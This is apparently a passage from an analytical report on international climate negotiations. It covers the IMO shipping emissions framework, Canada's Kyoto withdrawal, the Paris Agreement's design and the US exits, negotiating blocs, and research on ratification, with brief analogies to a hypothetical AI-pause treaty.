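Shipping runs almost entirely on oil and produces nearly 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) says the rules would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions. Each ship would have to meet two increasingly strict limits on the emissions from its fuel, or buy "remedial units" priced by which limits it missed. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

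IMO members can decide by vote, so oil exporters could not stop the framework by withholding consensus. Final adoption needed a two-thirds majority, but a motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

Before the vote, the United States had threatened countries with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials if they supported the framework. This reversed the incentive in Nordhaus's climate club, which would penalise states for staying out. The motion would have failed if five governments had switched sides, so the threats may have decided the outcome, but outsiders cannot tell how many votes they changed.

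In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop its Net-Zero Framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait and several other states argued that any rules needed consensus and should avoid punitive measures. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the framework survived the spring session, but that members could now propose changes to the draft.

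The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September the United States, Saudi Arabia and other producers still opposed the fund. Observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states supported central pricing and collection. By late November, several delegations were arguing that the treaty the IMO planned to amend did not allow mandatory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

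The December session ended without a vote on adoption. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for this second postponement. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), delegates approved a text as a basis for further talks. The text replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at some later date, and leaves the new targets open.

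The text also includes a proposal from a group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, under which companies that miss their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. They might earn a return on the money. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027. Talks resume in April 2027, and Tonga has warned that the text only postpones the main disputes.

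### Compensation or delay

A government that wants compensation will probably document its losses, say how much it wants, and cooperate more when others pay. A government that mainly wants delay has less reason to make demands others can meet, and may raise new objections when it gets what it asked for.

Some exporters probably did want help. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, counts compensation among the main elements of the Saudi position, alongside preserving oil revenue and avoiding commitments. According to Dessai, Iran treated diversification as a real opportunity. Of the four OPEC members that had submitted national reports to the climate convention by late 2004, only Iran discussed response measures in its report. Iran and Qatar also had large gas reserves and could gain if buyers switched from coal. Indonesia, which depended little on oil and hoped to attract offset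 projects, had already ratified Kyoto.

Saudi Arabia's conduct looks more like delay than an effort to win compensation. It demanded attention to its losses in almost every negotiation, but had not submitted a national report by 2004. It also disputed climate science and proposed text that nobody could accept, which a state seeking compensation has no need to do. It kept obstructing the talks after the concessions at Marrakesh. In the shipping talks, it opposed a central fund for developing countries instead of asking for a share of it.

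Other governments never offered Saudi Arabia a large payment, so nobody knows whether one would have changed its behaviour. The payment would have had to be very large, because OPEC's own forecast valued each year without Kyoto at $23 billion for its members, many times what the Adaptation Fund hopes to raise over four years for all developing countries. Even an exporter with a sincere claim could reasonably prefer delay to any fund that rich countries were likely to finance. Help with diversification might have won over Iran, but Saudi Arabia had little reason to settle for it as long as it could block decisions with almost no penalty.

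## Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto and the self-set targets of Paris

Canada also earned a large income from oil, but unlike Saudi Arabia it had a binding target under Kyoto. It ratified the protocol in December 2002, more than a year after President Bush had rejected it, and accepted an emissions limit of 6 per cent below its 1990 level for 2008–2012. In December 2011, with a year of that period left, it gave notice of withdrawal. No other state has withdrawn from the protocol.

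### Emissions, oil sands and the American refusal

Canada's Kyoto limit averaged 558 million tonnes a year, according to *Kyoto Obligations*, a report by NRTEE, a federal advisory body on the environment and the economy. Environment Canada, the federal environment department, put 2005 emissions at about 747 million tonnes, about a third above the limit. According to *Canada cuts CO2 emissions, but misses target* (2012), emissions peaked in 2007 and fell to 692 million tonnes in 2010. That was still 24 per cent above the limit.

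Fossil fuel exports account for part of the excess. Between 1990 and 2005, Canada's oil exports grew by 140 per cent and its gas exports by 170 per cent. Canada's total includes the emissions from extracting this fuel but not those from burning it, which count towards the buying country's total. Extraction takes a lot of energy in the oil sands of Alberta, where companies separate a tar-like oil from sand. Emissions from the oil sands rose from less than 20 million tonnes in 1990 to nearly 50 million in 2010, an increase that made up about a third of the growth in Canada's total. Canada would have missed its target by a wide margin even without the oil sands. But companies planned to expand production there, so a lasting limit on emissions also threatened future income.

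The cost of compliance was also uneven within Canada. According to the Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, Quebec's emissions were only 1 per cent over when measured against the national target, while Saskatchewan's were 66 per cent over. Quebec gets almost all its electricity from hydroelectric dams, while Saskatchewan produces oil and burns coal. The Conservative government that took office in 2006 had its strongest support in the oil- and gas-producing western provinces and declared from the start that it would not implement Kyoto.

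The American refusal made compliance more expensive for Canada, because the United States bought most of Canada's exports and American firms faced no Kyoto limit. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, described the problem for natural gas. Canadian gas supplied 15 per cent of American consumption, and a charge on the emissions from producing it would raise its price. American customers might switch to domestic coal, which pollutes more.

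Still, Canada ratified the protocol knowing that the United States would not. The American refusal became decisive only under a government that wanted to match American policy. That government promised to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020, the same target the United States had offered at Copenhagen, and it aligned its vehicle standards with American ones. The Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank, objected in *Canada's Kyoto math doesn't add up* that the government's own advisers thought Canada would probably benefit from acting before the United States.

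### The $14 billion estimate

Environment Minister Peter Kent announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011, on his return from the UN climate conference in Durban. In his statement, which the magazine Maclean's printed in *Canada out of Kyoto*, he said that staying in would mean losing thousands of jobs or transferring $14 billion to other countries, equal to $1,600 from every Canadian family. The $14 billion was an estimate of what Canada would have to pay for enough emission rights to cover its excess. Maclean's called it a penalty, but Kyoto had no fines.

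According to Environment Canada, the government expected emissions to exceed Canada's five-year limit of 2,792 million tonnes by 802 million. The NRTEE thought the excess could reach 926 million, because the government's plan gave firms credit for paying into a technology fund and for earlier action, neither of which would lower emissions during the period. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Kent later told a parliamentary committee that the $14 billion was a "budgetary number" based on carbon prices and international markets. He said the exact amount mattered far less than the decision not to spend billions on "hot air credits from depressed eastern European economies".

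Dividing $14 billion by 802 million tonnes gives a price of about $17 a tonne, far above the market price at the time. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that offset credits cost US$6.85 a tonne about two weeks before the announcement, and that Bloomberg's data implied an excess of 807 million tonnes. At that price, Canada would have paid about US$5.5 billion, or almost the same amount in Canadian dollars. Treasury & Risk's *Canada Mulls Kyoto Protocol Exit* (2011) gave a cost of $6.7 billion. A purchase of this size might have raised the price, but the former communist states were projected to have a surplus more than 16 times as large as Canada's excess. Even the government's figure of $14 billion was less than 1 per cent of Canada's annual GDP.

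Kent's better argument was that buying surplus allowances from Russia or Ukraine would have made Canada compliant without lowering world emissions. Offset credits could have paid for real cuts, although their quality varied. Canada could no longer comply through cuts at home. By December 2011 it was expected to exceed its target by more than a full year's emissions, and only one year of the commitment period remained.

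Kent also pointed out that Canada produced just 2 per cent of global emissions and that Kyoto did not cover the United States or China. The Pembina Institute replied that he had counted the cost of acting but not of delay. It cited an International Energy Agency estimate that each dollar not invested before 2020 would require an extra $4.30 of spending afterwards. But that estimate is for the whole world, and most of the benefit from Canadian cuts would have gone to other countries.

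### Why Kyoto's penalty did not bind Canada

The parties to Kyoto adopted a UNFCCC decision in 2005 that set penalties for excess emissions. A state that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allocation for the next period for every excess tonne. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances until the compliance committee reinstated it. For Canada, an excess of 802 million tonnes would have meant a deduction of 1,043 million, almost two years' emissions at its Kyoto limit. If a state made up the tonnes five years later, the extra 30 per cent would equal interest of a little over 5 per cent a year.

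Kyoto's penalty for missing a target, a deduction from the state's next emissions allowance, could hurt a state only if it had a target in the next period, and no state had to accept one. A government that expected a deduction could demand a looser target to offset it, refuse any target, or leave the treaty. Kyoto also barred offenders from selling allowances, but this made no difference to a state with none to spare. An AI pause that punished a breach by lowering the offender's future compute limit would have the same weakness if its members could leave at short notice.

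The process was also slow. According to Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan*, no one could determine whether states had complied until they submitted their 2012 emissions data, which was due by April 2014. After an expert review, states had another 100 days to buy any allowances they lacked, and that deadline fell in November 2015. Canada left long before then. According to the official notification, the United Nations' *Canada* (2011), it gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended.

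It remained unclear whether Canada still had obligations from its years as a member. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases a departing state from further duties but preserves obligations "created through the execution of the treaty" before it left. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) leaves open whether Canada still had to file Kyoto reports for those years, and notes that the protocol does not explain what happens to a departing state's obligations. Other treaties do. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, a state that leaves must still pay debts it incurred as a member. Canada continued to report its emissions under the 1992 convention but left out the additional information that Kyoto required.

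Canada could have avoided the deduction without leaving, by refusing a second target. The Green Party of Canada made this point and added that nothing in the protocol could force the country to spend money. Leaving did spare Canada a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The main consequence was criticism from abroad. Tuvalu's lead negotiator called the withdrawal an "act of sabotage", and the UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, said that Canada still had a legal obligation under the convention to reduce its emissions, according to UN News' *Canada’s withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*.

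### The second Kyoto period

Japan and Russia took the course the Green Party described. In December 2010 both announced that they would not accept targets after 2012, as Canada did that year, but they stayed in the protocol. Japan objected that Kyoto covered too small a share of world emissions without the United States and China. Further cuts would also have been expensive for Japan, because its industry already used energy efficiently and it had met its first target partly with forest credits and with allowances and offsets from abroad. Russia could have accepted a moderate target at little cost because it had surplus allowances, so abatement cost does not explain its refusal.

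New Zealand made the same choice in late 2012. Nearly half its emissions came from farming, mostly from cattle and sheep, and most of its electricity was already renewable, so it had few cheap ways to cut emissions. It remained a party to Kyoto but set itself a target for 2020 under the 1992 convention, which imposed no penalties. As a result, it lost the right to trade second-period allowances and credits, one of the few disadvantages that the Doha conference attached to refusing a target.

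According to the United Nations text, the Doha Amendment of December 2012 replaced the table of targets with a new one for 2013 to 2020. The EU members, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and a few other states had new targets. Kent had said a year earlier that the remaining participants would cover less than 13 per cent of global emissions. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The protocol still has 192 parties, according to the United Nations, but most never had a target.

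### What Paris changed

By 2015, negotiators had seen that states could refuse binding targets or leave before anyone enforced them. Under the Paris Agreement, governments set their own targets, so one that considers a cut too expensive can promise a smaller one. The binding duties are mostly procedural. States must submit targets, report on their emissions and progress, and take part in reviews of their reports. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress. A committee of experts oversees compliance, but the agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and it cannot penalize a state by making its next target stricter.

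This design let the United States join without a new vote in the Senate, which had set conditions in 1997 that Kyoto did not meet. President Obama's lawyers reasoned that the binding parts of Paris elaborated on the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved, and that existing American law was enough to carry them out. A binding emissions target would have undermined this argument. On the last day of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide cuts, and they insisted on changing it to "should". The organisers presented the change as a technical correction. Obama accepted the agreement on his own authority in September 2016.

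Negotiators also made it harder for one state to block the treaty. They applied Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold to global emissions instead of those of Annex I countries, and even China emitted too small a share to block the agreement alone. Paris took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, while Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

Canada also joined the Paris Agreement. It missed its 2020 Copenhagen target by a wide margin, even though the pandemic lowered emissions that year. Missing the target had no legal consequences, and Canada has remained a party to Paris.

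### Membership and results

In November 2025 the Paris Agreement had 195 parties, including the EU, according to Outlook India's *UNEP Warns World Still ‘Off Track’* (2025). Only Iran, Libya and Yemen had signed without ratifying. By then, only about a third of the parties had complied with the procedure by submitting new or updated targets that year, although these targets covered 63 per cent of global emissions.

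Many developing countries also attach conditions to their targets. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32 per cent below the level it would otherwise expect, or 43 per cent below with foreign support. In effect, it offered to make the extra cuts in exchange for a side payment. But Indonesia has no way to make donors pay, and they cannot be sure what it would have done without their money.

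Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares targets and policies with the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The table gives its projections of warming by the end of the century.

| UNEP report | Current policies | National pledges fully met |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

New pledges contributed little to the improvement in 2025. The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of it to changes in method and projects that the American withdrawal will cancel another 0.1°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), a co-author of the new report said the outlook for pledges worsened in 2026, partly because the United States had left and partly because researchers revised past emissions upwards.

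Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises the latest report, from October 2026. Global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, too close to the 2024 figure to tell whether they were rising or falling. Fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but the report's path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least requires a 45 per cent cut. If countries also met their long-term net-zero promises, warming would be about 2.1°C.

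The pledges lower projected warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies. This supports the suspicion that governments mostly promise what they already intend to do, though the gap could also be small because policies have caught up with earlier promises. The gap narrowed in 2026 largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with projections based on current American policies. Apart from that change, governments had made little overall progress toward matching their policies to their pledges.

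Supporters of Paris compare warming projections over a longer period. When governments adopted the agreement in 2015, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C, according to Anews' *World still headed for 2.5C of warming despite new climate pledges* (2025). Bill Hare, head of the think tank Climate Analytics, says the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Projected warming has fallen, but clean energy also became much cheaper over the same decade, and the projections cannot separate the effect of cheaper energy from that of the agreement.

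### The American exits

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. As under Kyoto, a state can give notice only after three years as a party and must then wait another year to leave, so the first US exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. President Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States returned after 107 days outside the agreement.

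| Treaty | Notice | Exit effective | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | None |
| 1992 climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | None |

The second exit was quicker because the three-year wait had already expired when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2025), records his government's notice a week later. When the exit took effect, a White House spokeswoman said the agreement had "wasted hard-earned taxpayer dollars, and stifled economic growth", as reported in E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026).

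On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). His government gave formal notice on 27 February, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) says the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. As of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but is still a party to the convention and has the duties it accepted in 1992.

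Leaving the convention will be harder to reverse, because only its parties can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, warns that the United States would find it very hard to rejoin if that required a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. But it also argues that the next president could rejoin without one, and it considers the withdrawal unlawful. The constitution does not specify whether a president may leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979, when President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan.

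Other governments did not follow the United States out of Paris after its first exit. When Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention in January 2026, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in UNFCCC's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that "all other nations are stepping forward together". The EU promised to continue working with other countries, according to AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026). In its October 2026 calculations, UNEP removed only the American pledge. But formal membership may hide a weaker response, since a government can stay in Paris and submit a modest target or none.

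### Shallow terms and wide membership

Supporters of Paris argue that it could include nearly every country only because its obligations were modest. The record since 1997 mostly supports this. Kyoto bound a few dozen states, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and New Zealand all rejected its limits at some stage. Under Paris, China and India also set targets, and the United States could join only because its target was not binding.

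The economist Scott Barrett, whose models predicted that treaties with many members would achieve little, criticises Paris because it leaves states as free as before to rely on the efforts of others. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested the agreement's system of pledges and reviews in a laboratory game in which players contributed money to avoid a shared loss. When players reviewed one another's pledges, they promised more but contributed hardly any more. Students playing for small sums differ from governments, which face voters and have years to adjust, but UNEP's figures also show governments promising much more than they do.

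The American exits complicate the supporters' case, because the United States left a treaty that required very little of it. Trump could have stayed and submitted a weaker target, or ignored the existing one without penalty. The agreement also set no fixed amount of climate finance for the United States to provide. A wish to escape legal obligations therefore does little to explain the exits. Leaving gave Trump a clear break with his predecessors' climate policy, which his supporters wanted, and he risked little because Paris has no penalty for leaving. The low obligations made membership easy, but they also meant that the United States lost little by withdrawing.

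Deeper obligations would probably not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, since the Senate would have had to approve them first. Senate approval would not have guaranteed continued membership either, since the United States gave notice to leave the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. A trade penalty might have changed the decision to leave, but the other parties would have had to impose it on the world's largest economy.

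The same shallow terms help explain why other states stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States left. Canada had used the American absence from Kyoto as a reason to leave, but a Paris target does not legally depend on what any other state does, and a government that fears American competition can lower its ambitions without withdrawing. The agreement could therefore survive the loss of the second-largest emitter, but its members had no agreed way to penalize the United States for leaving.

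## Negotiating blocs and shared cost positions

The United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and New Zealand all rejected Kyoto's limits at some stage and belonged to the Umbrella Group, a negotiating bloc. The bloc also included Australia, Norway and Ukraine, which accepted targets for the second Kyoto period. States with similar abatement costs have a reason to bargain together, but several of the main blocs contain states with very different costs.

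### Why states bargain in groups

Nearly 200 governments take part in the climate talks, and they decide most matters by consensus because they never agreed on a general voting rule. A chair can ignore an objection from one government, as the president of the Doha conference did with Russia, but can hardly ignore objections from fifty.

Groups also let countries share the work of negotiating. Several meetings run at the same time, and a poor country with three or four delegates cannot attend them all. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) lists sharing this burden, exchanging information and gaining bargaining power as reasons for forming groups.

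UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* counts 16 negotiating groups. The table covers the eight that matter most for disputes over cost. The membership data come from UNFCCC's *List of Negotiating Groups*.

| Group | Members | Cost position | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group | 11: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States | Mostly rich, with expensive cuts at home; Ukraine had surplus allowances | Commitments from all large emitters, emissions trading |
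| European Union | 27 | Varied, from nuclear-powered France to coal-burning Poland | Deeper cuts by all large emitters |
| G77 and China | 135 developing countries | Almost every kind | Developed countries act first and pay |
| Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) | 39 | Tiny emissions, severe damage from warming | Warming below 1.5°C, money for adaptation and damage |
| Arab States | 22 | Many depend on oil and gas income | Attention to response measures, no singling out of fossil fuels |
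| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 25, including China, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia | Many have fast-growing emissions or export oil | A firm line between developed and developing countries |
| BASIC | Brazil, South Africa, India, China | Large economies under pressure to accept limits | Room to develop, more effort from rich countries |
| Independent Association of Latin America and the Caribbean (AILAC) | 8: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru | Mostly middle-income, with small shares of world emissions | Ambitious targets from all countries, including developing ones |

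The United States is still on the list, although it has left the Paris Agreement.

The other groups are the African Group (54 members), the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (53), the least developed countries (44), the landlocked developing countries (32), the Mountain Group (10), the Environmental Integrity Group (6), Grupo SUR (5) and ALBA (5), an alliance that Venezuela and Cuba founded. Many countries belong to several groups. The Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa, belongs to five.

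### How far cost explains membership

Before Kyoto, the main rich countries outside the EU coordinated as JUSSCANNZ (Japan, the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Norway and New Zealand). Most of them expected cuts at home to be expensive and wanted to buy emission rights abroad. After Kyoto, all except Switzerland joined Russia and Ukraine, which had surplus allowances to sell, in the Umbrella Group. Its members' costs differed widely, but buyers and sellers both wanted emissions trading with few restrictions. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, the group also wants equally strict reporting rules for all countries and rejects the division between Annex I countries and the rest.

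Recent changes in the group's membership have little to do with cost. SPREP's *The key players* (2023), a guide from the Pacific islands' environment agency, included Russia and Belarus, but the current UNFCCC list does not. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, another member, probably explains their absence better than any change in energy interests. The United Kingdom, which had no bloc after leaving the EU, joined in 2023.

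Cost also doesn't explain some divisions within Latin America. Honduras and Nicaragua are neighbours with low incomes and low emissions. Honduras belongs to AILAC, which wants developing countries to do more, while Nicaragua belongs to ALBA and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which put the responsibility on rich states. Their governments' politics seem to matter more than the cost of cutting emissions.

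Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, tested the role of economic interests in the positions of most of the parties. They coded government proposals on two issues from the two years before the 2009 Copenhagen conference. The first was how much Annex I countries together should cut their emissions by 2020. Annex I countries proposed 31 per cent on average and developing countries 42 per cent, with Russia lowest at 25 and Bolivia highest at 49. The second was how much developed countries should pay for emissions cuts in developing countries.

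Bailer and Weiler measured how far each country stood from the median proposal, treating a position near the median as more cooperative. Countries with larger economies were further from the median on both emissions cuts and finance. In their model, Annex I countries were 8.9 percentage points from the median on emissions cuts, and developing countries were 2.8 points from it. On finance, Annex I countries were closer to the median than developing countries, which Bailer and Weiler interpret as an offer of money in place of cuts. The share of oil, gas and coal in a country's GDP had no measurable effect on its distance from the median on either issue.

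This is weak evidence against the importance of cost. The fossil fuel share of GDP only roughly indicates abatement cost, and the question about emissions concerned Annex I's cuts, so a developing country could ask for a high figure at no cost to itself. Where a country had submitted no proposal, Bailer and Weiler used its group's, so an oil exporter that left the matter to the G77 would appear to agree with the other members. Developing countries also outnumber Annex I countries, so the median on emissions cuts was bound to lie close to their proposals.

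### Oil exporters and island states in the G77

The G77 includes all 22 Arab States and 36 of the 39 members of AOSIS. Kuwait depends on oil income that a strong climate treaty would reduce, while Kiribati may lose much of its land to the sea without one. The value of each cut (b in the joining condition) is therefore very high for Kiribati and probably negative for Kuwait.

The two countries still agree about their own cost, c, and the side payment, s. Neither wants a binding limit on its own emissions, and both want rich countries to pay, although for different things. The G77 can therefore defend its members' exemption and demand money without settling how deeply the world should cut emissions.

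When the island states ask for money, China, India and more than a hundred other countries support them. In 2022 the whole G77 backed the loss and damage fund, which rich countries had resisted for decades. Small islands and the poorest countries have also won some privileges of their own. Castro and colleagues mention a reserved seat for small island states on the board that supervised Kyoto's offset credits, and a waiver of registration fees for projects in the least developed countries.

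Poorer members of the G77 help shield its oil exporters, since an exemption that includes Kiribati is much easier to defend than one for Kuwait alone. The group also supports the exporters' own claims, as it did before Kyoto when it took up OPEC's proposal for a compensation fund. The alliance hurt island members when exporters delayed decisions on adaptation.

Members of a bloc do not have to agree on everything, because they can also speak for themselves or through smaller groups. In 1994 the Alliance of Small Island States proposed that developed countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2005. OPEC members opposed this, but the proposal did not threaten the exemption for developing countries. The conflict was sharper at Copenhagen, when Tuvalu asked for a new binding agreement that would also cover large developing countries. Other small island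 states and some African countries supported it, while China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it.

Tuvalu does not belong to the G77, and Palau left in 2004 because it thought AOSIS could serve its environmental interests better. Few others have left. Developing countries have instead added smaller alliances to their G77 membership, although Blaxekjær and Nielsen note in *New Narrative Positions* that observers have often called a split in the G77 inevitable. An island state can demand deep emissions cuts through AOSIS and money through the G77, so it has little reason to leave either.

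### Did Annex I itself shape positions?

Annex I countries may support one another because they have similar interests, or because the 1992 list placed them on the same side. To separate these explanations, Castro and colleagues coded reports of about 90 days of talks between December 2007 and December 2009. They counted how often each of 173 countries and groups openly supported statements by nine active speakers. They left out individual EU members because the EU speaks for them.

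In a regression, they controlled for characteristics such as income, emissions and vulnerability to climate change. They also compared each Annex I country with the five most similar countries outside Annex I, and vice versa. The table shows how Annex I membership changed the share of each speaker's statements that a country supported, in percentage points.

| Speaker | Regression | Matched comparison |
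|---|---|---|
| Russia | +4.0 | +5.4 |
| European Union | +0.6 | +1.6* |
| United States | +0.4* | +1.3* |
| AOSIS | −0.2 | −0.9* |
| African Group | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Tuvalu | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| China | −0.5 | −1.4* |
| India | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.2* | −1.8 |

*Not statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

All the effects have the expected direction. Most look small because countries rarely commented on one another's statements and, on average, supported less than 1 per cent of any speaker's. In their 2014 article, Castro and colleagues kept their conclusion that the split had widened the existing divide between developed and developing countries.

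The matched comparison is less reliable than the regression, because only seven or eight Annex I members were similar enough to any developing country to be included. Several were probably former communist states, and some of those shared Russia's interest in surplus allowances, which could explain part of the large effect for Russia. The data also cover only open sessions, while governments make most of their deals in private.

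In *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen (2023) used software to score how similar each pair of countries' speeches were, using 959 speeches by 169 countries at the annual climate conferences from 2010 to 2016. Pairs of Annex I countries scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than pairs with only one Annex I country. Controlling for differences in income, UN voting, distance and other factors reduced the gap to 0.35. Pairs of developing countries scored only 0.13 higher than the mixed pairs, and the controls reduced that gap to 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

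Smaller groups differed widely. With controls, pairs of AILAC members scored 1.08 higher, BASIC members 0.68, the least developed countries 0.39 and the Like-Minded Developing Countries 0.34. AOSIS and OPEC membership made practically no difference. The speeches of Tuvalu and Singapore, a rich member of AOSIS, had less in common than those of an average pair of countries. Genovese and colleagues conclude that members of a group have more similar positions when they are economically alike. Shared vulnerability to climate change also made speeches more similar, but only among developing countries, and the effect was weak.

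These scores measure what governments talked about more than what they wanted, because one country can demand climate finance and another can refuse it in nearly the same words. A shared language may also affect the scores, since pairs of Spanish-speaking countries scored 1.16 higher in one test and most AILAC members speak Spanish. Even the fullest models explained only about 8 per cent of the variation between pairs, so group membership is a weak predictor of any particular country's speech.

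Both studies found that the Annex I division mattered beyond the differences between countries that they controlled for, but neither could observe how the talks would have gone without the list. The similarity scores also suggest that developing countries can defend a common exemption without having the same priorities.

### How a list creates its defenders

Castro and colleagues suggest three ways in which a list can divide negotiators. Delegates who meet mainly within their own group come to trust one another and see the issues the same way. Groups also settle their positions before they meet the other side, which leaves less room for compromise. Finally, members of an exempt group have a privilege to protect, even if they have little else in common.

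The third explanation fits an episode from 1998, when Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on emission targets. Neither offer would have cost China or India anything directly, but other developing countries blocked the move because they feared it would set a precedent for commitments of their own. Their resistance also discouraged the kind of voluntary step the United States had been asking for.

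Annex I gave the G77, an alliance that had existed since 1964, an exemption to defend, and the exemption had no expiry date. Earlier environmental treaties had mostly avoided open-ended exemptions. They gave developing countries more time and technical help but did not excuse them from obligations completely, according to *Institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021).

Castro and colleagues propose automatic graduation, under which a country loses its exemption when it passes a set threshold. The UN already does something similar with the least developed countries, whose status depends partly on income and on measures of health and education. São Tomé and Príncipe has recently graduated, but the UN has postponed Angola's graduation. States can still ask for a delay under such a rule, but countries do not have to negotiate a new list of exempt countries each time one grows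 richer.

When a treaty sorts states into categories at the start, the states in a category can become a bloc that later defends it. States would find it easiest to agree on a graduation rule, which sets when an exemption ends, before they have an exemption to lose. The same would apply to an AI pause that exempted states with little compute.

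## Statistical evidence on which states ratified and which promised more

The histories of the United States, Russia and Canada cannot show how much abatement cost mattered in general, because each government also had other reasons for what it did. Researchers have therefore compared many countries. For Kyoto, they mostly asked which states ratified and how soon. Almost every state joined Paris, so for that agreement they asked which states promised more and how credible the promises were.

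### The grid of vulnerability and cost

In 1994 Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed sorting states by how much a pollution problem harms them and what it costs them to reduce it. Their *National Self-interest* (2002) reviewed how well the idea had performed. Vulnerable states with low costs should be "pushers" that demand strict rules, and less vulnerable states with high costs should be "draggers" that resist them. "Bystanders" could act cheaply but have little reason to, while "intermediates" need action but would find it expensive. The table places four states from the climate talks in these categories.

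| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander: Russia | Pusher: Tuvalu |
| High abatement cost | Dragger: United States | Intermediate: China |

Tuvalu emits almost nothing and could lose much of its land to the sea. Russia's surplus allowances kept its cost low, and its president showed little concern about warming. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta themselves describe the United States as a "dragger" because it cited high costs and scientific uncertainty.

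China fits the grid worst. It depends on coal and has low-lying coasts, so it should have been more willing than the United States to accept limits, yet it refused any binding target under Kyoto. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that governments act on the risk they perceive, and that China should favour emissions cuts more strongly if it comes to see rising seas as a greater threat. This is plausible but makes the grid harder to test, because a researcher can explain almost any misfit afterwards by saying the government saw the risk differently.

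The grid's predictions largely held for the ozone treaty, and governments accepted stricter rules once the cost of complying fell. The grid explained only the pushers' behaviour in a European agreement to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain, and most other states stayed passive. Ian Rowlands applied it to climate policy in 1995, scoring 24 countries on the damage they faced and the cost of cuts. Only 11 behaved as predicted, while random guessing among his three kinds of behaviour would have got about eight right.

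### How a study of time to ratification works

Most statistical studies of ratification consider how long each state took to ratify, as well as whether it did. This distinguishes Fiji, which ratified Kyoto in 1998, from Australia, which waited until December 2007, even though both were members by 2010. The studies use a method from medicine, where statisticians study how long patients survive after treatment.

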